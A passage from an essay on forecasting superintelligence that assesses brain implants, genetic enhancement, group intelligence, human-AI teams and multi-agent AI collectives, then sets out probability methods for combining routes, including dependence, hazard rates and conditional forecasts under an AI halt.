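Electrodes also kill neurons. Benson-Tilsen says that current ones kill more than they record, and doubts that anyone could safely scale up to millions of them. If each of a million electrodes killed ten neurons (again an invented figure), the loss would be only 10 million out of 86 billion, or about 0.01%, but it would fall in the regions that the implant was supposed to improve. Insertion can also tear blood vessels and leave scar tissue that weakens the signal over time.

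Surgeons can reduce the damage by staying outside the brain tissue, but the signal is usually poorer. Synchron, an American company, threads a device with 16 electrodes through a vein until it rests beside the part of the brain that controls movement. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to insert 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads directly into the brain.

### What the human trials have restored

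Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received an implant in January 2024 and learned to move a computer cursor by thinking about it. Several weeks later, some of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain, and the company adjusted its software to get more from those that remained. It reported that he reached about 8 bits per second on a cursor task, while its own engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. By January 2026, Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in its trials.

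Speech decoding has improved too. In 2023, two research groups in California enabled women who could no longer speak intelligibly to produce 62 and 78 words per minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. A year later, a group at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to decode the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease, and got about 97% of the words right. Paradromics, another American company, received permission in late 2025 for a long-term trial that aims to restore speech.

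These benefits are large for the patients, but they are evidence about restoring lost function. The patients could already think of what they wanted to say, and the implant bypassed a broken connection. A device that lets someone who cannot speak produce 78 words per minute would slow most other people down. None of these trials was designed to show that an implant makes a healthy person better at reasoning, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from their progress to superintelligence.

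Merge Labs is more openly interested in enhancement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company, which launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. It wants to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, which could reach far more of the brain without cutting into it. If this worked, it would remove the strongest medical objection to giving implants to healthy people. At launch, Merge Labs had a research plan but no results from patients.

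### Why not use a screen?

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body, without surgery. Someone who wants to search the internet can use their eyes and fingers. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is specialised for interpreting them. Faster delivery would help little, because the slow part is understanding the information.

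Benson-Tilsen adds that programmers don't know how to write software that would do something useful with a brain's signals in the middle of a thought. He is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons already organise themselves around one another. One version would link distant regions of a single brain, and another would link two people. Two linked people might exchange ideas that neither could put into words, though they would not become one mind with twice the ability. Linking two people might need about a hundredth as many connections as linking the regions of a single brain, so researchers could try it earlier.

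The best defence of interfaces starts with how slowly people convey information. The eyes take in information quickly, but speech carries only about 40 bits per second and typing is usually slower. If someone needed an hour to describe a mental picture to a designer, an implant that could read the picture directly would save most of that time. People also may not have to write the software that Benson-Tilsen thinks we don't know how to write, because a machine learning system could train on one person's brain signals while the brain adapted to the system. Deaf people who receive cochlear implants adapt in a similar way, learning over months to hear speech in what at first sounds like noise. After years of this mutual training, a person might use the software as readily as their own memory.

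This reply rebuts the claim that implants could never beat a keyboard. It gives less support to implants as a route to superintelligence, because most of the added intelligence would be in the software. Other people could use the same system through a screen, and other software could use it with no human delay. A useful experiment would give one group an AI system through an implant and another group the same system through a screen, then set both groups difficult problems. Only the difference between their results would be due to the interface.

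### Abler people or a superintelligence

A gain of 7 IQ points would matter more to a society than to any one child. If a whole generation gained 7 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145, and between six and seven times as many above 160. Science would probably advance faster. But the cleverest of these people would be similar to the cleverest people now, so ordinary embryo selection doesn't lead to superintelligence if that is defined by comparison with the best human minds.

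A person seven standard deviations above the mean is a harder case. They might well understand things that no one else could, and Bostrom thought that biological enhancement could probably produce at least weak forms of superintelligence. But they would still think at the speed of neurons, need sleep and exist as a single copy, so they would have no chance of passing the organisational test. Ten thousand such people might pass it together, and they would then be a collective superintelligence.

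Genetic enhancement could conceivably lead to superintelligence, but only if biologists solve the epigenetic problem, the genetic scores stay accurate far outside the range of their data, and a society allows people to use them. Even then, the first enhanced people would be unlikely to reach adulthood before the 2050s. A forecaster who expects AGI around 2030 should give this route almost no chance of coming first unless AI stalls or governments stop it for decades. The sign to watch for is a healthy monkey born from eggs or sperm made from stem cells in a laboratory, followed by several more that grow up healthy.

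Brain implants will very probably give paralysed people much better speech and movement, and may later make some healthy people quicker at working with machines. No one has convincingly described how implants could go on to produce a superhuman mind without AI supplying the intelligence, so forecasters should count that outcome under machine intelligence.

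## Assessing networks of people and machines

Lists of routes often have a single entry for networks or organisations, which can mean people who communicate better, people who work with AI, or AI agents that work only with one another. These need to be assessed separately because nobody can make people think or talk much faster, while a company can run as many copies of an AI agent as its computers allow.

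### Whether existing organisations qualify

Large firms already beat the best individual at many tasks. No single engineer could design an airliner, for example. But large firms can't pass the organisational test, because it uses organisations like them as the standard. Genewein and colleagues set that standard at tens of thousands of experts, which they describe as roughly the size of a large corporation or an entire specialised research field. To pass, a network of people would have to do in one year what such an organisation could do in ten, and the organisation would already have the internet of 2010.

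The world's scientists are a harder case. There are several million of them, so they can outdo 30,000 experts on work that divides well, such as cataloguing species. But few problems can be divided among millions of people, and hiring more scientists rarely cuts ten years of work on a problem to one year. Bostrom's objection that nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community still applies.

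Genewein and colleagues consider a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it does no better with the help of a large group of people than it does alone. A human-AI team could then never be the first superintelligence, because the AI would fall short until people could no longer improve its performance, at which point it would qualify without them. They decided against this definition, partly because people might use AI to far outperform today's organisations while still contributing themselves. Such a team could count as superintelligent under the ordinary organisational test.

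### Experiments on the intelligence of groups

Superintelligence requires breadth, so it matters whether a group that does well at one task also tends to do well at others. Individuals show this pattern, and a single statistical factor usually accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in their scores across mental tests. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups, using 699 people in two studies (*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, 2010).

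In Woolley and colleagues' first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. The groups then played checkers against a computer. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.28 on average, and one factor, which the researchers call *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation. A group's *c* correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The average intelligence of its members correlated with that result at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

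The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and found a factor of almost the same size (44%). Across both studies, *c* was higher in groups whose members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. It also rose with the proportion of women, apparently because women did better on the eyes test.

The original team has repeated the result several times. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, the factor explained 49% of the variation in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that communicated only by text. But Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly.

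The failures took different forms. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found differences in group ability, but members' own IQs explained about 80% of them. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) found that two factors fitted their data better than one, although they had only 29 groups. They also point out that the largest meta-analysis in favour of *c*, which covers 1,356 groups, includes only studies that used the original team's online tests.

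Rowe, Hattie and Hester put the average correlation between *c* and performance on a separate task at 0.26, half the correlation found with the original checkers game. Older meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and group performance. A manager who wants a good team therefore has little reason to prefer a test of *c* to ordinary IQ tests.

Even if *c* is real, we can learn little from it about superintelligence, because it measures only how groups differ from one another. If every group in Woolley's studies had scored half as well, the factor would have been the same. To find out whether groups outperform their members, researchers have to compare the two directly.

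In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) did this with 105 pairs of students. On a test of abstract patterns, the pairs got 80% of answers right, compared with 69% for the average member working alone. On a set of misleading arithmetic problems, the scores were 70% and 48%. These gains are large, but a pair could achieve much of them by letting its better member answer. Both students had also tried each arithmetic problem alone beforehand.

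Woolley and colleagues suggested that raising a group's intelligence should be much easier than raising an individual's, for example with better collaboration tools. That seems right, and such tools could be very valuable. But people would still have to read and discuss each other's work at human speed, and there's no evidence that connecting them better would make a large organisation ten times faster. A forecaster should give this version of the collective route almost no chance of reaching superintelligence without AI.

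### What became of the chess teams

Vinge proposed in 1993 that chess tournaments allow teams of people and computers. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

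In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and programs enter in any combination. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were unusually good at directing their programs and deciding which one to trust in a given position.

Their kind of skill lost most of its value as the programs improved. Today's programs are so much stronger than any person that a human partner adds very little in a normal game and can easily do harm by overruling a good move. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly all games between top players end in draws. Vinge was right that human-computer teams could beat both people and computers, but in chess that advantage was temporary.

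### Whether teams beat the better partner

Chess might be unusual, since it has fixed rules and a clear winner. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on other tasks, published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks such as medical diagnosis and image labelling. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever partner was better alone.

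The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the team beat them both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI. One research group ran the same experiment with different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the team 90%.

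In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when it is wrong. If so, as AI improves, people will come to lower the team's score on more and more tasks, as they did in chess.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later review by the same researchers, which AI agents update automatically. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all about generative AI and nearly all absent from the earlier review. Teams still did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The uncertainty ranges of the two reviews overlap, so the new results are not good evidence that teams have become worse, but they count against the hope that more capable AI would make teams beat both partners. Only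 171 results allowed a comparison with the better partner, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

Some ways of working together look more promising. In the 2026 review, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the experiments from the 2024 review and finds that AI explanations were associated with better teamwork when people also learned whether their answers had been right, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. A plausible reason is that people can't learn when to trust an adviser if they never see the results.

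The strongest reason not to dismiss human-AI teams is that the 2024 review leaves out tasks that neither partner could do alone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may have been such a task, since Alpöge guided Claude for much of the work. Such teams could produce the first superhuman results in many fields. A forecaster should still count the teams under machine intelligence, because the period in which people contribute much may be short.

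### How AI agents could form a superintelligence

In one of the pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AGIs acts as a single agent. A fully automated company, for example, could pursue a plan that no agent inside it knows in full. It might then solve problems too large for any one agent, much as a research institute can take on questions that no scientist could answer alone.

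Division of labour would help because each agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A thousand agents could each study a different part of a large program and pass on only what the others need. They could also specialise, although specialisation in today's groups is often superficial, with the same model following different instructions. Most of the present gain seems to come from working in parallel.

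The agents might coordinate through a market. An agent that needed a proof checked could offer a payment, and the cheapest reliable checker would take the job. Prices would direct computing power to where agents valued it most, without any of them understanding the whole system. Alternatively, one agent could manage all the others. A human chief executive needs layers of managers because nobody can talk to 10,000 employees, but an AI executive might be able to. Copies of one model could also share what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that training makes to their networks.

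Someone could build such a group deliberately, or it could form without a plan as companies connect their agents to each other's to save money. An unplanned group would be much harder to forecast because it would have no launch date and possibly no owner who knew how capable it had become.

### When many agents beat one

A group of agents usually uses more computing power than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison for 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the group. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions separately, a group with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning in a game, where each step depends on the ones before it, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse. The agents had to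 split a fixed amount of computing power and use part of it for messages, which left out some of what the sender knew.

Mistakes also spread from agent to agent. Groups whose agents worked independently amplified errors about 17-fold, and a coordinator that checked their work reduced this to about fourfold.

Groups also helped less as the individual agents improved. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding others tended to make the results worse. This suggests that groups partly make up for weak agents, so better models might make groups unnecessary. But better models also let people attempt harder tasks, which a single agent will again mostly fail, and those are the tasks that matter for superintelligence.

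Other comparisons are less favourable to groups. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team and a single agent each succeeded on 73.9% of a set of simulated household tasks, even when the team had two to three times as much computing power. *PACE* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement between studies to the choice of tasks and how researchers equalise budgets. In one question-answering study, debating agents beat a single agent only when the budget was too small for either to finish reasoning. With at least ten times that budget, the single agent led by 2 to 4 percentage points.

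Larger groups of agents can do well on big projects. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. The first seven doublings in group size therefore added an average of about 2.4 percentage points each, and the last three about 1.4 each.

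Extra agents also saved time, but took much more total work. Eight agents had passed 30% of the tests when the researchers checked at 90 minutes, while 128 agents had done so by 30 minutes. The larger group took a third of the time but used about five times as many agent-hours (64 rather than 12).

One reason for the extra work is that agents have to keep track of what the others are doing. If every agent might need to talk to every other, a group of $n$ has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, which is 28 pairs for eight agents and more than 500,000 for 1,024. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured how much text groups of up to 32 agents processed while building web applications. The amount per agent was lowest at about eight agents, but the total for the same job rose with every increase in group size. A larger group is therefore worth using only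 if it produces something better or sooner, which this experiment did not measure. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) also attributes falling performance in larger groups to the burden of coordination, and not just to agents having too much text to read.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula for how many members of a group contribute independent evidence, which in some cases reaches a hard ceiling. A simple example with an invented number shows why. Suppose agents estimate some quantity, and the errors of any two of them correlate at 0.2. Averaging $n$ estimates is then only as good as averaging

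$$\frac{n}{1 + 0.2(n-1)}$$

independent ones. For 100 agents this is 4.8, and for a million it is still just under 5.

Dividing a large group may be the best way to organise it. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) finds that 100 agents running on a small model did better when split into medium-sized teams working separately than when working alone or as one team. At equal cost, teams of ten also overtook a much stronger model, so numbers can sometimes substitute for individual ability. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) similarly finds that a single long effort eventually gains less from extra computing power than a fresh attempt would.

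The most impressive result from a group came in September 2026, when OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations for how fluids move can break down in a finite time. According to OpenAI, the group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once. The Next Web reports that it took about 88 hours, which makes about 880,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as 44 people would work in ten years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

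But nobody knows how much the size of the group mattered. *Avalon-M1* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not try the problem with one agent working alone. OpenAI's researchers also moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another, so people did some of the coordinating.

### Why this case is hard to forecast

A forecaster needs to know how good the agents will be, how many of them companies can run, and how much a larger group adds. The machine intelligence forecast already has to estimate the first two. What a larger group adds depends so much on the task that nobody has a reliable general formula. Kim and colleagues could predict the best way to organise a group in 87% of new cases, but their model explained only 37% of the variation in how well the groups performed.

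The supply of agents is probably not the main obstacle. If 30,000 experts work 2,000 hours a year for ten years, they work 600 million hours in total. If each AI agent were as good as an expert and worked at human speed without breaks, about 68,000 agents could match that in one year. Even if coordination wasted 90% of their effort, about 680,000 would be enough, far fewer than the upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist.

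This calculation works only if the wasted share stays fixed. If each doubling of the group adds less than the one before, more agents may never be enough. On the pandoc task, even if every doubling kept adding 1.4 points, raising the score from 55% to 90% would take more than 30 billion agents. That figure is not a forecast, since it extends a trend from one program and one model. But it suggests that waiting for a better model would often be better than buying more copies of the current one.

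Better organisation could change this. Most of these experiments used models trained to work alone, and agents trained together on the group's results might waste much less effort. Progress could then be sudden, because a new way of organising agents needs no new chips and a company could apply it to millions of existing copies within days.

Like the company staffed by AI agents, other AI collectives belong under machine intelligence in a forecast. To include them without double counting, a forecaster can ask how likely a group is to pass the organisational test if no single system does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single system has a 30% chance of passing by some date, and that a group has a 10% chance if no single system passes. The total is then 30% + (0.70 × 10%) = 37%. The most useful evidence for raising that 10% would be a group that beats a single agent with the same budget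 on tasks the single agent mostly fails, and whose advantage keeps growing as the group expands from a hundred agents to ten thousand.

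## Combining the routes into one forecast

A forecaster who expects machine intelligence to arrive first still has to decide how much the other routes add to the probability of superintelligence. In 1993 Vinge wrote that having several possible means was "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". If one fails, another may succeed. How much confidence this should add depends on whether the routes would fail for the same reasons.

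### The argument from several means

Suppose each route has some probability $p$ of producing superintelligence by a given date, and that the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, so

$$P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

If five independent routes each had a 20% chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Superintelligence would therefore be likely even though each route would probably fail.

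Now suppose that all five also need some shared condition, such as continued improvement in computer chips, and that this condition has a 60% chance of holding. If it holds, each route has a one in three chance, independently of the others. If it doesn't, they all fail. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, because 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2, but the total is now

$$0.6 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5\right) = 52\%.$$

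The total has fallen by 15 percentage points, although nobody has changed the estimate for any single route. Other invented values for the shared condition give a wide range of totals:

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Each route's chance if it holds | Each route's chance overall | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 60% | 33% | 20% | 52% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 39% |
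| 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row the extra routes add nothing, because all the routes succeed or fail together. Dependence can also raise the total. If exactly one of the five routes were certain to succeed, and all were equally likely to be the one, each would have a 20% chance and the total would be 100%. Five estimates of 20% are therefore compatible with any total from 20% to 100%, so a forecaster has to judge how the routes are related before combining the estimates.

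One practical way to do this is to ask how bad news about one route would change the estimates for the others. In the example with the 60% condition, learning that one route has failed lowers the chance that the condition holds from 60% to 50%, and the chance that each remaining route succeeds from 20% to about 17%. After four failures, the fifth route has only about an 8% chance. Vinge's argument relies on the extra routes as backups, but backups are much less useful than they first appear if each failure makes the remaining ones less likely to work.

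### What the routes share

Computing hardware is the most obvious shared condition, since three of Vinge's four means depend on it directly. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The number of means supported his confidence that it would happen, but he based the date on the hardware trend alone. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, likewise based three of his four scenarios on the future of Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips.

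Several routes can also depend on the same unknown fact. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, in which case those computers might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion. At the time, that would have made both emulation and machine intelligence seem further off. Now it would set back forecasts for emulation much more than those for machine intelligence, since language models have reached expert level in several fields without anyone settling how much a neuron computes. Forecasters should therefore check from time to time whether the routes still depend on the same facts.

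The dependence can also run from software to hardware. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software. Large projects fail, buyers lose interest in faster chips that no one can use properly, and manufacturers slow down before reaching any physical limit. Eventually materials research stagnates too, partly because scientists lack new computers. A failure in AI would then hold back every route that needs computers. AI's recent success makes this story unlikely in the near future, but a collapse in AI investment could have similar effects. Emulation researchers might benefit from cheap unsold chips for a few years before the lack of better ones held them back.

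Research funding is harder to classify because changes in it can affect the routes in the same direction or in opposite directions. A deep recession would probably set back all of them. But if governments halted AI development, some of the money and researchers might move to neuroscience, making emulation more likely as machine intelligence became less likely. Since fewer than 500 people now work directly on emulation, even a small share of AI's budget would make a large difference.

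A large enough war would stop progress on every route. Vinge thought in 2007 that fear of nuclear terrorism had distracted people from a greater danger, a return to the standoff of 1970 to 1990, when tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have exploded within days. He called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom similarly expected superintelligence if scientific and technological progress continued and no disaster destroyed us first. Quoting either prediction without its condition overstates its author's confidence. A smaller war could have mixed effects, such as destroying chip factories but increasing military spending on AI.

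To include such conditions, a forecaster can estimate every route separately within each scenario, combine those estimates as though they were independent, and then average the results, weighting each scenario by its probability. If hardware, funding and war can each turn out well or badly, there are eight scenarios, and five routes would need forty estimates. Few people could make forty careful estimates, so it seems better to pick the one or two conditions that would change the answer most. For the next few decades, the best condition to pick is probably whether AI research continues at roughly its present pace.

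### Which route comes first

The formulas so far give the chance of success by a fixed date. To work out which route will come first, forecasters can use hazard rates, where a hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If each route has a constant rate $\lambda$ and the routes don't affect one another,

$$P(\text{route } i \text{ comes first}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots + \lambda_n}.$$

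Each route's chance of being the first to reach superintelligence is proportional to its rate, and that chance stays the same however long it takes for one of them to succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that machine intelligence arrives at a rate of 10% a year and emulation at 0.5%. The probability that emulation comes first is then 0.5 / 10.5, or about 5%. If a halt on AI development cuts the machine rate to 1%, that probability rises to 0.5 / 1.5, or about 33%, although emulation's own rate has not changed.

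The median waiting time, by which superintelligence is as likely as not to have arrived, is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) divided by the total rate.

| | Emulation comes first | Median wait if the forecast leaves emulation out | Median wait if it includes emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 5% | 6.9 years | 6.6 years |
| Halt on AI | 33% | 69 years | 46 years |

Including emulation brings the median forward by 23 years if there is a halt, but by only four months if there isn't, which is far less than the uncertainty about machine intelligence. So when one route dominates, a forecaster can ignore the minor routes if they want only an overall date, but not if they want to know what would happen after a halt.

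The 33% figure holds only if the halt lasts until one of the two routes succeeds and does not slow emulation. If the halt lasts only ten years and the machine rate then returns to 10%, emulation's chance of coming first is about 9%. Governments frightened enough to halt AI might also restrict other digital minds, and if they cut both rates tenfold, emulation's chance would fall back to 5%.

The same calculation can include a war that permanently stops all research. If such a war had an invented rate of 0.5% a year, the probability that superintelligence arrives first would be 95% without a halt (10.5 / 11) and 75% with one (1.5 / 2). The probability is lower with a halt because superintelligence would take longer to arrive, leaving more time for a war to happen first, though an actual halt might also change the risk of war.

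### When the rates change

Real hazard rates are rarely constant. A technology that needs several breakthroughs has almost no chance of arriving while most of them are missing, but a much better chance once only one remains.

Sandberg (2014) modelled this for emulation in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. He generated 100,000 possible futures by computer, each with randomly chosen dates for sufficient computing power, a scanner that could handle a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Emulation arrived when the last of the three did. Each future also had a random budget for computing and a random date when serious research on scanning began. The scanning and neuroscience dates both counted from that start, so they shared a condition within a single route, and a late start delayed both.

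Among the futures in which emulation eventually arrived, it did so before 2040 in only 2.4%, but before 2064 in half. From these and his other published figures, we can work out the average hazard rate in each period:

| Period | Share of successful futures in which emulation arrives | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2040 | 2.4% | 0.1% a year |
| 2040–2053 | About 23% | 2% a year |
| 2053–2064 | 25% | 4% a year |
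| 2064–2080 | 25% | 4% a year |

A constant rate with the same median of 2064 would have given a 30% chance of emulation before 2040, more than ten times too high. A forecaster who knows only the median date of a distant technology should therefore be careful about turning it into a yearly rate.

The dates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. Sandberg describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, and using an older set of data on computing costs raises the chance before 2040 to 10%. Hardware never becomes good enough in 20% of the futures with the main data and in 51% with the older data. In 56% of the main model's successful futures, hardware was the last piece to arrive. AI companies have since bought so many chips that hardware now looks less likely to be the final obstacle, and the biology more likely.

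That is an example of spillover, which breaks the assumption that routes don't affect one another. The largest spillover probably runs from AGI to emulation, which is decades away without AGI but could follow it within a year or so. Emulation's rate would then stay close to zero for years and jump once AGI existed, but by then machine intelligence would already have been the first route to reach human level.

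Ignoring this can produce a badly wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives emulation a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, but 37 of those 40 percentage points are for cases where superintelligent AI arrives first and helps to build it. The chance that emulation comes first by 2040 is then 3%. But if the forecaster converts the 40% into a constant rate over 14 years, the rate is about 3.6% a year. Combined with a rate of 10% a year for AI, this gives emulation a 23% chance of coming first by 2040. The arithmetic is correct, but the method counts emulations that superintelligent AI helped to build as if they had arrived before it.

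Forecasters on Metaculus seem to have avoided this mistake. In late 2025, 434 of them together gave emulation a 1.3% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence, in Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016). The central estimate in Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) was November 2073. If we convert that date and the platform's central date for AGI, about 2033, to constant rates, emulation should have about a 13% chance of coming first, ten times what the forecasters gave it. Different people answered the questions and the definitions don't match exactly, which may explain part of the gap. But we would expect a gap in this direction if emulation's rate starts low and depends on AI.

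### Forecasts that depend on a policy or a stall

Sarma and colleagues point out that decision-makers can learn little from a 20% forecast of some event about whether their actions would change it. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how a timeline would shift under different levels of investment or diplomatic agreements. The minor routes are worth estimating for questions like these.

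Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI research has an 80% chance of continuing at roughly its present pace. If it does, machine intelligence has a 95% chance of producing superintelligence by 2060, and the other routes come too late to matter. If AI research stalls or governments halt it, machine intelligence has a 20% chance, emulation 20% and everything else 5%.

- Counting only machine intelligence, the overall chance is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%.
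- If AI stalls, all the routes together have a 1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 39% chance.
- Counting every route, the overall chance is therefore 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 39% = 84%.

The minor routes add only 4 points to the overall forecast, but they nearly double the chance of superintelligence after a stall. Publishing only the overall figure of 84% would hide this effect, which is the part of the forecast most relevant to a decision about a halt. A government that believed machine intelligence was the only route would expect a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2060 after a halt, while this forecaster expects 39%.

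The weight a conditional forecast deserves depends on who is using it. A government deciding whether to join a halt can make the condition come true, so it should look at the forecast for that case. An investor or a charity with no influence over the halt has to multiply that forecast by the chance that a halt happens. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses this method to estimate the chance that emulations could reduce the risks from AI. It gives a 10% chance that they would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that, if so, world politics would permit a moratorium on AI, for a combined chance of 1%.

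The halt also has to last until emulations are built, which the memo assumes would take 12 months. The memo treats the halt's collapse as another constant hazard. At a rate of one in twelve per month, the halt would have a probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of lasting the 12 months. This assumes AGI already exists and can help with the work. Without AGI, emulation would take decades, and even at a collapse rate of 5% per year, a halt would have only a 37% chance of lasting 20 years.

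People who keep several conditional forecasts also need to know when to switch between them. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on observable triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind longer timelines. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 suggests that the second trigger could come soon, though "led" and "substantially automated" may not mean the same thing. A forecaster worried about a stall would also want triggers for moving to longer timelines, such as two years in which Claude's share does not rise.

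### Errors to check for

Before trusting a combined forecast, it is worth looking for four mistakes.

- The routes may have different endpoints. According to the memo, expert dates for human emulation generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, which sets out the rules for the question on which route comes first, requires an emulation that is functioning, lasting and sane. Neither is a superintelligence. A forecaster should choose one endpoint, such as passing the organisational test, and add the time each route would need to get there from its own milestone. For emulation, that includes the time to build over a billion chips.
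- The list may count one route twice. In the example with a 10% machine rate, adding "companies of AI agents" as a separate route with its own 10% would cut the median wait from about seven years to three and a half. It would also halve emulation's chance of coming first, so the error spreads to routes that have nothing to do with AI agents.
- The forecaster may have assumed independence without noticing. Even if the routes really were independent, the errors in the estimates might not be, because one person's general optimism about technology affects all of them. If each of the five 20% estimates should have been 10%, the total falls from 67% to 41%. (Listing components separately may also make people judge the whole more probable.)
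- The forecast may leave no room for routes that nobody has listed. Vinge told the USENIX audience that scenarios do "not cover the space of all surprises". An invented rate of 0.2% a year for unknown routes would give them a 2% chance of coming first alongside the other two, and 12% under a halt. An unknown route is easy to neglect while AI is advancing quickly, but a forecast that covers a long halt needs an explicit allowance for it.

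## Checking whether separate analysis improves forecasts

Listing routes separately could improve a forecast by reminding people of possibilities they would have overlooked. It could also worsen the forecast, because people tend to judge a possibility more likely once someone has named it. Psychologists have measured both effects since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars and hospital patients. A few people also forecast superhuman intelligence years ago and said which route they favoured, so we can check some of those judgments.

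### Incomplete lists

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their diagram for a car that won't start had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Some participants saw the full diagram, and others saw it with three branches removed. Both groups imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches they saw. Anyone who noticed that a cause such as a broken ignition was missing should have counted those cars under "all other problems".

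People who saw the short tree failed to count most of the cases from its three missing branches under "all other problems". College students who saw the full tree put about 47 of the 100 cars under those three branches and "all other problems" combined, but students who saw the short tree put only 14 under "all other problems". Experienced mechanics did better, but they still put only about 22 cars there when the full tree implied 44.

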